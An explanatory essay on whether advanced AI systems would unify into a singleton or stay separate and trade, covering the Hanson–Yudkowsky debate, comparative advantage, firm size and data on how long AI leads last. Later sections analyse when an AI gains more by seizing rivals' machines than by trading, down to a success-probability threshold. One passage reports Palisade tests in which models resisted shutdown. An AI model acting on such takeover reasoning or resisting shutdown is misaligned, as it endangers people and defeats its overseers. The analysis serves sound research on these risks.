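# Trade, specialization and the limits of firm size as reasons why AI systems might stay separate

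## What it would mean for AI systems to merge or to stay separate

Some writers on the long-run future of AI expect many capable AI systems to end up as one agent, either because one outgrows the rest or because several agree to combine. Others, most notably the economist Robin Hanson, expect the systems to stay separate and trade with each other, as firms and nations do. Their argument rests mostly on the economic gains from trade and specialization, and on the problems that keep ordinary companies from growing without limit.

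Suppose a drug company, a shipping line and a national electricity operator each run an AI system that can make long plans and carry them out with little supervision. The drug company's system needs power and freight. It can buy both, leaving three separate parties, each free to refuse a bad offer. The three systems can instead merge by agreeing to pool what they control under one authority or one set of goals. Or one of them can take what it wants from the other two, for example by breaking into their computers, or grow so fast that they no longer matter. Unification means many systems coming under one decision-making authority, whether by growth, conquest or merger. None of these outcomes has to be final, just as companies may trade for decades and then merge, and large ones may break up.

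### What counts as one AI

AI systems are often hard to count, while companies usually aren't. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets Anthropic's AI model Claude speed up a home internet connection. The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT-7, a cluster of small Qwen agents probes the router, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with all of them. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The eighteen Claude agents might be one actor or eighteen, and the GPT and Qwen agents might be separate actors or parts of the same one.

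Several running programs can count as "one AI" in three ways. They may share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to an input. They may share goals, so that each works for the same outcomes whatever software it runs on. Or a single owner or authority may be able to direct them and decide what happens to whatever they hold. In practice, programs can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

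Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small real case of agents with the same weights working for people on opposite sides of a sale. In December 2025 the company had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then haggled over real belongings with no human stepping in. In the run that counted, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, and the copies struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one exchange, the seller's agent priced a ten-year-old folding bike at about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65.

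The stakes were low and the traders were colleagues, so the experiment can't show how copies would behave if they had a lot to gain from colluding. One exchange, however, suggests that copies might come to favour each other without anyone telling them to. An agent whose owner had let it buy itself a present asked for nineteen ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". There is no sign that this changed the price.

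The reverse arrangement, with many models under one authority, is already common. Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" AI agent is often made up of instances of several models. They also report that Alexa runs on a custom build of Claude, so one company's product can depend on another's model.

AI systems can also have more or less similar weights. A commenter on the essay *AGIs as collectives* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can) describes a range that starts with two bit-for-bit identical programs. Next are programs that run the same network but have separate memories, followed by networks that descend from a common ancestor in training, networks of the same design trained from different random starting points, and networks with nothing in common. The commenter doubts that a sharp line divides one AI from many,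 and suggests cutting every cable between two groups of computers to test whether both sides still pursue goals. Two halves of one tightly built system would presumably fail this test, but two copies of a capable model would pass even though their weights are identical.

Goals are harder to observe than weights or title deeds, but for some purposes they matter more. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna takes the blame for whatever either does. The twins' bodies are the same in every case, so whether the law has to treat them as one agent or two depends on how their goals relate. If Betty does not care about Anna, the law has to treat them as two, because punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat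 them as one.

It is unclear which account fits copies of today's models. In tests by Palisade Research, some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when also told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues cite these tests and take the results to suggest that the self-interest of at least some models extends to their copies. The inference is weak because the added wording changed both whether other copies existed and whether the shutdown was permanent.

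AIs that manage the same legal entity might, over time, come to be those that share the same goals. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run, and that would hold money and computing power in its own name. An AI managing an A-corp would risk losing those resources if it shared control with an AI that had different goals. They therefore expect managers to grant high-level powers only to AIs with the same goals, and expect A-corps whose managers have conflicting goals to go broke. This prediction depends on managers being able to tell which AIs share their goals, but Arbel and colleagues also warn in the same article that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

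The economic arguments about AI unification are mainly about authority. Trade needs at least two parties who can each say no, and a copy that must obey an instruction is not trading with whoever gave it. Weights and goals matter because they affect what there is to trade and how hard it is to trade. Identical copies start with identical skills, and parties that want the same thing have less to bargain over and less reason to cheat. A group can look like one agent from outside without being under a single authority. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a paper on when it makes sense to treat a group as a single agent, gives a market of buyers and sellers as an example of a team whose members may not share objectives. The drug, freight and grid systems could likewise coordinate their actions while remaining three separate authorities.

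### The singleton, the 2008 debate and the em

The most complete form of unification is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and can contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does, so the three AI systems could keep trading indefinitely under one. Bostrom also counts a world with no ruler in which everyone has converged on the same values.

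The best-known argument over whether AI will lead to a singleton, a single power that dominates all others, took place on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, held that an AI able to improve its own design could "foom", the debaters' word for a fast, local rise in capability that leaves all others far behind. He thought some advances in AI would bring sudden jumps in capability, so that even among projects that shared their progress, one might make a further discovery that gave it the option of taking over the world. Hanson found the speed hardest to believe because it was so far out of proportion to earlier growth. He argued that firms which need inputs from each other share in each other's gains, and that most conflict in modern society takes place within systems of peace and property.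 They also disagreed about which outcome to want. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent, while Hanson was wary of the war that creating one might require.

Much of Hanson's side of the debate concerns whole brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains, close enough to the originals to do their work. Making one would take good enough scanning, good enough models of brain cells and cheap enough computers. In 2008 Hanson called brain emulation the largest technological disruption he could foresee that was more likely than not to occur. If cheap computers arrived last, he expected ems to displace human workers gradually as costs fell. If a modelling breakthrough came last, the group that made it could suddenly gain enormous wealth. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that ems obedient enough to protect their owners'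 wealth would also be obedient enough to help someone build a singleton by force. Ems would have human motives, but anyone with the file could copy them, so they might form superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

### Dividing work without dividing ownership

Most of what follows relies on four economic terms. A firm is an organization that directs people and equipment under one authority. A market is where separate owners exchange goods or services at prices they agree on. A transaction cost is the cost of finding, agreeing, checking and enforcing an exchange between separate parties. For example, the drug company's system must find a carrier, settle a rate, confirm that the goods arrived and have some remedy if they didn't. A coordination cost is the cost of making the parts of a divided task fit together, and it arises both within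 and between organizations. The economist Ronald Coase made transaction costs central to the subject in 1937. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts his argument that firms exist partly because using prices is costly.

The benefits of specialization don't show that specialists will stay separate, because a single organization can also divide labour. If one owner bought the drug, freight and grid systems, it could leave each doing what it does now, as departments of one company. A hospital employs surgeons and accountants without making either learn the other's job. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes both arrangements for groups of advanced AIs. Specialized agents could form a capable collective through an economy of agents, or they could coordinate in a more centralized way.

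*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives a numerical example that separates the two questions. Six coders each have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at the two tasks, so weakness in either task lowers it sharply. A coder or writer alone scores 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both tasks and scores 5.

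Size then enters. Write L for competence, m for the number of workers and c for how well they coordinate, which is 0.75 for all twelve people. Output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor represents the gains from dividing work more finely, which rise quickly at first and then level off. The last factor represents the strain of working with more colleagues, partly offset by what each worker gains from building on those colleagues' output. This factor shrinks as the firm grows whenever c is below 1. Output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1, which here is six.

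| How the twelve people work | Total output |
|---|---|
| Twelve people working alone | about 43.6 |
| One firm of twelve | 158.9 |
| Two firms of six, each with three coders and three writers | 165.3 |

In this example, workers produce far more together than alone, and a single firm captures about 95 per cent of that improvement. Keeping two firms adds only the last 4 per cent or so of output. Both firms have the same mix of coders and writers, so neither is specialized relative to the other. Only the coordination term favours keeping them separate. If c rises from 0.75 to 0.82 and everyone's skills stay the same, one firm of twelve outproduces two firms of six. At c = 1 or above, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size.

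The numbers are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc", so the 4 per cent is not an estimate of any real quantity. The argument doesn't depend on that figure. Someone who expects AI systems to stay separate for economic reasons has to show both that dividing the work is beneficial and that one authority would organize the divided work worse than several authorities trading with each other would. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't establish the second.

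The example also leaves out the cost of transactions between firms. Its two firms sell to the same customers and never deal with each other, whereas the drug, freight and grid systems would do so constantly. They would do better apart only if the extra coordination costs of a single authority exceeded everything they spend on finding, bargaining with, checking and suing one another. AI could change both costs. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI agents to reduce transaction frictions substantially as they take over market research and price checking. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model can hand each other their complete working state and pursue a common objective, which no human workforce can do.

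## Whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the economy

If one AI project improved much faster than everyone else, it would soon need little from the drug, freight and grid systems. Hanson's main objection to this story predates the 2008 debate. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999, revised 2001) argued that people who write about future technology expect too much autarky, which means producing everything one uses without trade. They imagine space colonies that import almost nothing, refrigerator-sized factories that can build any consumer product, and small groups that overtake the world by themselves.

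### Why connected economies grow faster

Hanson's reason is that progress in one industry depends on progress in the others. Each generation of smaller computer chips, for example, is harder to design than the last, and designers keep succeeding partly because a richer world can spend more on the problem. A country that cut itself off would have to pay for its next chip out of its own income and invent for itself whatever it used to buy. Hanson points out that when regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

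Hanson thought economic growth could accelerate again. The world economy had doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century, compared with about every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming. But he doubted that the next acceleration would happen in one place. To outgrow everyone else, a small group would need a field in which progress depends only on earlier progress in that field, and the group would have to be able to keep making progress at will. Success in that field would also have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet fitted this description.

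He thought that even nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, might not fit it. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of GDP, and spending on manufacturers' physical equipment about 5 per cent. Control over atoms would make the equipment very cheap, but would directly save only that 5 per cent. To make finished goods cheap, someone would also have to automate quality control, waste handling and error recovery, which would take much better AI than anyone had.

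This argument is strongest against a project that withdraws from the economy altogether. A project might instead buy chips and electricity like everyone else but sell very little of what it learns. Hanson imagined such a company, UberTool, in a 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted. UberTool would work on a set of tools that help improve each other, sell a few minor patents, and keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries.

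The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to get better at building tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it much more productive than other teams. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought instead that computers had not yet improved human thinking enough for the gains to become self-sustaining. In any case, one failed team is weak evidence about all possible teams.

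### Improving what you are best at and buying the rest

In his 2009 Foresight Institute essay *Singularity, part 3*, AI researcher J. Storrs Hall argued that a self-improving AI should work on whatever it does best and buy everything else. For example, an AI that is good at software should sell software and buy better chips.

Hall roughly estimated that 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields that improve AI, and assumed that together they improved it about as fast as Moore's Law was improving computer chips. A single human-level AI would contribute about one thirty-thousandth as much, so its own research would barely change its abilities. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

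A large enough AI could improve itself as fast as the market improves the things it could buy, and would then have no reason to keep trading. Hall argued that the size required keeps growing. Once a human-level AI costs less than a human worker, many people will use AIs to work on chips and software, so the market will improve faster too. An AI may get better at making chips, he wrote, but so will Intel. He assumed that the AI would put 10 per cent of its resources into improving itself, but claimed that his conclusion would hold at 100 per cent, and even if the research needed only 1 per cent as many people as he had estimated.

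Hall still expected rapid growth. He imagined the 30,000 researchers resigning in favour of 30,000 AIs, with their salaries spent on servers to run the AIs. He estimated that within a decade those AIs would be doing the work of about five billion people. That means doubling roughly every seven months, a rate he considered an upper limit.

The weak point in Hall's argument is the assumption that the first AI does about as much research as one person. He criticized stories of overnight takeoff for assuming superhuman ability at the start, but his own result depends just as heavily on the AI starting without it. His earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (2007), suggests how this assumption could fail. There he argued that the scientific community is the best example of open-ended self-improvement, because memory and lifespan limit what any individual scientist can learn. He added that anyone able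 to build a human-level machine could also build one that works like a scientific community. A company that owned such a machine would need to buy much less research from others.

AIs could also keep trading with each other while humans dropped out. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, discussing Hall's argument. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a job that another AI finishes in what feels like an hour would seem to take a human a month and a half. The AIs would therefore buy mental work from each other, and the whole group could leave humans behind without any one AI dominating the rest. For a while, humans could still sell things like manufactured goods and practical know-how that nobody has written down. Sotala expects the know-how to protect them less and less, because AI is good at learning patterns from data and businesses have a reason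 to collect that data. This outcome could be very bad for people, but it wouldn't be unification, because the group would still contain many separate parties.

### What happens if a project can supply itself

Yudkowsky agreed that reliance on suppliers holds a project back. In "Total Nano Domination", also in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he asked what would happen if a technology removed that reliance. Someone in Engelbart's position has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and can't make either better or cheaper. His improvements lead to further improvements only in the things he makes himself. A molecular factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself would supply its own power and equipment, so a much larger share of its gains would compound within the project.

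Yudkowsky didn't think this made a nanotechnology takeover certain. A factory might make 50, 90 or even 99 per cent of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. Countries could approach full self-replication at a similar pace. The winner would also need weapons or some other means of governing, which would take a great deal of work to design and debug. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without giving any one group a sudden advantage.

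Yudkowsky was more worried about a project that could also supply its own researchers. In his example, molecular factories already exist, several countries are running ems at ten thousand times human speed, and one country finds a way to make its ems think 50 per cent faster. A fifty-minute lead over the others gives its ems almost a year of working time to find the next improvement. In today's economy, a laboratory result of that size often has little immediate effect, because using it means building a new factory. Yudkowsky claimed that races in his imagined world would be much less stable than races are now, though he didn't claim that they must end with one winner.

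Hanson replied, in comments on a neighbouring post, that automating production doesn't require doing all of it in one place. Different groups could each automate the steps they know best and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary computers do most of their hard calculations on their own processors, even though sending data to specialized machines elsewhere costs very little.

AI's history since then has mostly favoured Hanson on this point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, notes that Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the breakthroughs that began in 2012 came from running neural networks on graphics chips, and most later progress has needed far more computing power. AI projects have therefore relied heavily on hardware that other companies make. That could change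 if an AI found much better ways to use the chips it already had, because better algorithms don't require new chip factories.

### Three technology landscapes and the risk of starting a race

In his comments on Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape, according to how easily one project can pull ahead of the others:

- On a smooth landscape, nobody comes to dominate even if the projects share nothing.
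- On a steep landscape, the result depends on sharing. A project that keeps its advances to itself can outgrow the rest through compound growth, but if everyone shares, even the leader controls only a small fraction of the total progress.
- On a landscape with cliffs, one project can pull decisively ahead even if everyone shares, either through one more discovery or by quitting the sharing agreement, watching what the others publish and building up a private advantage.

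Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs.

"Total Tech Wars" argues that expecting a race can cause one. Every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone who wants to can describe it as a war. A group that thinks its rivals will accept only total victory will stop cooperating with them, tolerate less disagreement at home and put everything into getting ahead. Rivals who see this have good reason to do the same. Hanson therefore asked people not to talk about AI in a way that would make others expect a fight. He hoped firms developing ems would seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on each other, because each expected the others to do so. He also thought governments have a poor record of picking technology races they can win and tend to overestimate the advantage of being first.

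Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" because one project can win everything without anyone fighting. He also argued that expectations can bring about that result only on a steep landscape. Secrecy wouldn't let anyone dominate on a smooth one, he said. If there are cliffs, someone gets the chance to take over no matter how trusting the others were, and he expected an AI with hostile goals to gain far more by using that chance than by trading. Hanson replied that people can make any technology look winner-take-all by expecting others to treat it that way. He said anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than earlier technologies needs a further argument, and he had not yet heard a convincing one.

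Hanson's warning is useful even if nobody knows whether AI's landscape is steep or has cliffs. If it is only steep, a belief in cliffs could lead projects to stop sharing and so produce the single winner they feared. The warning doesn't show that there are no cliffs, however. Whether there are depends on how large the jumps in AI progress are and how quickly other projects can copy them.

### How a time lag becomes a lead

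Hanson and Yudkowsky also include Hanson's list of factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Two of them are information leaks, which let followers imitate the leader, and shared technical standards, which help followers understand and use what leaks out. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

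A simple example shows why the speed of growth matters as well. Suppose that followers can always match what the leader had four months earlier. The leader's advantage is then whatever it has gained in those four months:

lead = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1.3x |
| 4 months | 2x |
| 2 months | 4x |
| 1 month | 16x |
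| 2 weeks | about 400x |

The figures are illustrative and don't measure any real AI system. If capability doubles every four months and followers copy the leader with a four-month delay, the leader stays twice as capable as its followers for as long as they keep copying. If capability doubles every month, the same delay gives a lead of 16x. At Hall's upper limit of a doubling about every seven months, the lead would be only about 1.5x.

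In this example, steady growth doesn't widen the gap, but accelerating growth does if copying doesn't speed up too. If followers also learned to copy within one month, the monthly doubling would leave the leader only 2x ahead. AI could help followers copy faster by studying rivals' products and reproducing their methods, but they might still have to wait for chips and power stations.

The example leaves out what the leader might do with its advantage. A project 16x ahead might be able to stop its rivals from copying it, for instance by hiding its work or breaking into their computers, and it might use its lead to grow faster still. Either would break the assumption that the others stay four months behind. The example also assumes smooth progress, so it can't represent a single discovery that gives the leader a decisive advantage before anyone has time to copy it.

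### What the evidence from 2024 to 2026 shows

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected AI improvements to stay local because differences in design would make it hard to transfer a change from one system to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in earlier technologies. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson clearly right about this. Most leading systems now use neural networks, largely of a single design called the transformer, so a better transformer can help with speech, text and images. But people spread most of these improvements, and the AIs themselves weren't trading. The review credits Yudkowsky with better predictions elsewhere. He expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, and saw little future in Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising.

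More recent figures suggest that leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leading model held it for about seven weeks.

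Those figures count models, so the leader also changes when a company replaces its own best model. In a separate Epoch AI list, the first five reasoning models to set a record were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and all except Gemini came from OpenAI. One company could therefore stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a better idea of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. The delay also depends on the task, and was about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

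The four-month figure is rough. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The scores are also uncertain, and the ranges for GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 overlap. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (range 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (range 155.4 to 165.8).

Progress has also sped up without leaving one model permanently in front. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and most of the changes of leader came in the faster period. This is some evidence that acceleration doesn't always produce a runaway winner. We can't infer much from it about monthly doubling, partly because index points can't be converted into doublings of capability and so can't go into the formula above.

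Yudkowsky worried about a project that supplies its own researchers and speeds up sharply as a result, but none of this evidence comes from a period in which capability grew many times faster than it does now. The evidence also consists mainly of scores for models that outsiders can test. A company that used its best model only for its own research, as UberTool would have done, could build a large lead before that lead appeared in the index. Even an accurate record of every project's progress could look steady until one project's capability suddenly jumped.

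## Comparative advantage between AI systems, and when trade beats seizure

If leads in AI stay short, many capable systems will exist side by side, and some will be better than others at nearly everything. The usual economic reason for a strong system to trade with a weak one is comparative advantage. A producer does best by specializing in what it gives up least to make and buying the rest, even from someone who is worse at making everything. David Ricardo worked this out for countries in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy. His reasoning also applies to two AIs, as long as neither can copy the other or take what the other owns.

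### Two AIs with ten hours each

Suppose AI A and AI B each have ten hours of computing time a day. A is faster at both engineering and mathematics: in one hour, it can produce 100 engineering designs or 50 mathematical proofs, while B can produce 30 designs or 40 proofs.

In an hour, A can make either 50 proofs or 100 designs, so it gives up two designs for each proof. B can make either 40 proofs or 30 designs, so it gives up only three quarters of a design for each proof. B therefore has the comparative advantage in proofs, even though A makes them faster.

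If A and B each split a ten-hour day equally between designs and proofs and don't trade, A makes 500 designs and 250 proofs while B makes 150 designs and 200 proofs, for a total of 650 designs and 450 proofs. If B instead spends all ten hours on proofs, it makes 400. A then needs one hour to make the other 50, which leaves nine hours for designs. The same machines now make 900 designs and 450 proofs, a gain of 250 designs.

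The two still have to agree on an exchange rate. B loses if it gets less than three quarters of a design per proof, and A loses if it gives more than two, but any rate in between benefits both. At 1.25 designs per proof, A gets 200 proofs for 250 designs. Each AI then has as many proofs as it had without trade, but A has 150 more designs and B has 100 more.

Ricardo's own example works the same way. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. If each country makes both goods for itself, they need 390 men in total. If England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, they need 360.

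### When the weaker AI can run the stronger one's software

Unlike Portugal's climate, which can't be moved to England, A's software might run perfectly well on B's machines. If B's hardware is as good as A's, B can then also make 100 designs or 50 proofs an hour. Either AI now gives up two designs to make a proof, so no exchange rate would benefit both. The same 450 proofs take nine of their combined twenty hours, and the other eleven produce 1,100 designs. Copying the software therefore adds 450 designs to what the AIs made alone, compared with 250 from trade.

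Ricardo considered a similar change, in which England finds a better way to make wine. He wrote that the trade "must immediately cease", because England would do better to make its own. He added that a large enough improvement could reverse the trade, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. Similarly, B could start trading with A again if B improved its copy more for one kind of work than for the other.

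A has a reason not to give its software away, as the daily totals show:

| Arrangement | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 500 designs, 250 proofs | 150 designs, 200 proofs | 650 designs, 450 proofs |
| Trade at 1.25 designs per proof | 650 designs, 250 proofs | 250 designs, 200 proofs | 900 designs, 450 proofs |
| B copies A's software for free | 500 designs, 250 proofs | 600 designs, 200 proofs | 1,100 designs, 450 proofs |
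| B pays A 250 designs a day for the software | 750 designs, 250 proofs | 350 designs, 200 proofs | 1,100 designs, 450 proofs |

Compared with trading, a free copy leaves A with 150 fewer designs a day and B with 350 more. Both therefore do better than by trading if B gives A between 150 and 350 designs a day for the copy. The AIs would then be trading software instead of proofs. Hanson allowed for such deals in a 2008 post (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), where he suggested that AIs might buy and sell parts of their minds.

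A software licence is harder to enforce than a sale of proofs. A and B can swap proofs for designs a few at a time, so neither loses much if the other cheats. But once B has A's software, B can stop paying and keep using it. If A expects this, it will refuse to sell, and the two will stay at 900 designs a day instead of reaching 1,100. A court that could inspect B's machines might solve the problem. Regular updates might also solve it, if A sold each new version only to customers who had paid for the last one.

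A could also keep its software and rent B's machines to run it on. Ricardo discussed the equivalent for countries and thought that if English capital and labour could move to Portugal, it would be best to make both the cloth and the wine there, which on his figures would take only 340 men. In his experience, owners mostly kept their capital at home, partly because of its "fancied or real insecurity" when it was out of their control. A would have the same worry about running its software on B's machines, because B might be able to copy it.

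Yudkowsky pointed out that several parties can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep other AIs out. Hanson doubted that very strong rights over ideas would last. He wrote that a few companies could in theory own every word and charge for each use, but nobody would enforce such a system. He thought future societies would probably enforce more limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, just to keep the peace. If he is right, AIs will find it easier to rely on deals over land and power than on software licences.

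### Differences that survive copying

Suppose the drug company, the shipping line and the electricity operator all switched to the same AI software. The three systems would have identical skills but would still have plenty to trade. The drug company, for example, would still need power and freight, because copying a program doesn't create a power station or a ship.

Owning different equipment doesn't always create a comparative advantage, however. If B has copied the software but its chips run everything at half speed, it can make 50 designs or 25 proofs an hour. B then gives up two designs for each proof, just as A does, so they have no reason to trade. If B's chips are slow only at designs, it can make 50 designs or 50 proofs an hour, and gives up just one design for each proof. When B makes only proofs and A only designs, they produce 1,000 designs and 500 proofs a day, compared with 750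 designs and 500 proofs if each splits its time equally. A weaker AI is a useful trading partner when it lags the stronger one more at some tasks than at others.

Some of these differences would last much longer than others. B can match A's chips by buying the same ones, if someone will sell them. Private data, such as a drug company's trial results, is as easy to copy as software once it leaks, so it gives an advantage only while its owner can keep it secret or the law stops others from using it. Cheap electricity from a river, which matters most for tasks that use a lot of power, such as training new models, lasts longer because nobody can copy the river. A permit to sell a medicine or dock at a port lasts as long as the authority that issued it is willing and able to enforce it.

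Market competition could also drive out a weaker AI without anyone using force. If A's software can make 100 designs in an hour of computing time and B's can make only 30, A can afford to pay more for that hour. A commenter on the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the same argument about people: if AI can fully replace human work using fewer physical resources, humans keep a comparative advantage "only in theory". In practice, whoever controls the resources that keep a person alive could get more work by using them for AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* also raises this argument against the claim that human wages will hold up.

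The same reasoning applies to B, but the result depends on whether B owns its machines. If it does, it can rent them to A and live on the income. If it rents them from someone else, A can outbid it and B stops running. Both outcomes are compatible with Ricardo's argument, which starts from a fixed quantity of labour in each country and explains how to use it. The argument doesn't cover whether someone else could make better use of the food that kept the workers alive.

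### Trade is better than isolation, but that is all the theorem proves

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading. In the example, the two AIs together get 250 more designs by trading than by not trading, even though A is better at everything. But A and B can also merge, or A can try to take B's machines.

If A and B merge, a single authority can run A's software for all twenty hours and make 1,100 designs and 450 proofs. That is more than they make by trading proofs for designs and the same as they make under a licence. The merged system also has no licence fee to enforce. Comparative advantage therefore gives A and B no reason to stay separate unless merging has drawbacks of its own.

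Staying separate can also use a lot of resources. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that if many parties can physically attack each other, they will devote huge resources to defence and deterrence. Suppose that A and B both run A's software but each has to spend one hour a day guarding against the other. They have eighteen working hours left between them, enough for 450 proofs and 900 designs. Guarding reduces their output by 200 designs a day, which cancels the gain from moving from ordinary trade to a licence.

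Seizure changes who gets the output. If A takes B's machines intact and runs its own software on them, A gets all 1,100 designs and 450 proofs. Trading gives it 650 designs and 250 proofs, and licensing at the fee in the table gives it 750 designs and 250 proofs. The theorem assumes that B's ten hours belong to B, so it can't rule out seizure.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky describes two imaginary countries that trade hot dogs for buns, which cuts one country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. He accepts this arithmetic, but says the gains depend on everyone's labour continuing to exist. Comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once there were cars. Nor did it guarantee that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be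 worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people living on it.

He also explains why a weak seller might earn little even if nobody attacks it. Someone might value a cookie at more than $77, but won't pay $77 if another seller has the same cookie for less. Likewise, an AI that sells proofs can charge no more than its customer would pay to get them another way, such as by running another copy of a better AI.

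Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that studying economics can make people worse at noticing when seizure beats trade. Courses teach that trade is better than isolation, he wrote, so students get used to comparing only those two options, even though killing the other party and taking its property may bring a larger gain than either. He also blamed the habit of dividing inputs into labour and capital, because someone who thinks of advanced AI as capital, like a moulding machine in a factory, won't ask what it wants or whether it might turn on its partners once it is strong enough.

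Byrnes is right about the theorem. His claim about economists is harder to judge, because it rests on his conversations with them and his reading of their work. One reader replied that economists leave out AI coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of one. If so, they disagree with Byrnes about technology rather than misunderstand trade. Several economists who commented agreed with Byrnes that their colleagues have a blind spot.

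### How likely success has to be before seizure pays

In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with goals hostile or indifferent to ours that has just gained a decisive lead. It gets 10 "utilons", or units of whatever it values, if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. He expected it to take over, and asked whether Hanson agreed that an AI would do so if it alone had nanotechnology.

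These payoffs describe an AI that is certain to succeed. If it might fail, it has to weigh the prize against the risk. Write p for the chance of success and L for what a failed attempt costs, beyond the trade it gives up. Seizure has the higher expected payoff when

1,000p − L(1 − p) > 10

which is the same as

p > (10 + L) ÷ (1,000 + L)

| Cost of a failed attempt (L) | Seizure pays if the chance of success is above |
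|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

If the AI would lose nothing by failing, a 1 per cent chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile, because the prize is a hundred times what trade would bring. If it would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it needs slightly better than even odds. Rivals can therefore protect themselves by making an attack less likely to work or by making failure worse for the attacker. For example, they could shut down an attacker that fails, or agree in advance that none of them will ever trade with it again.

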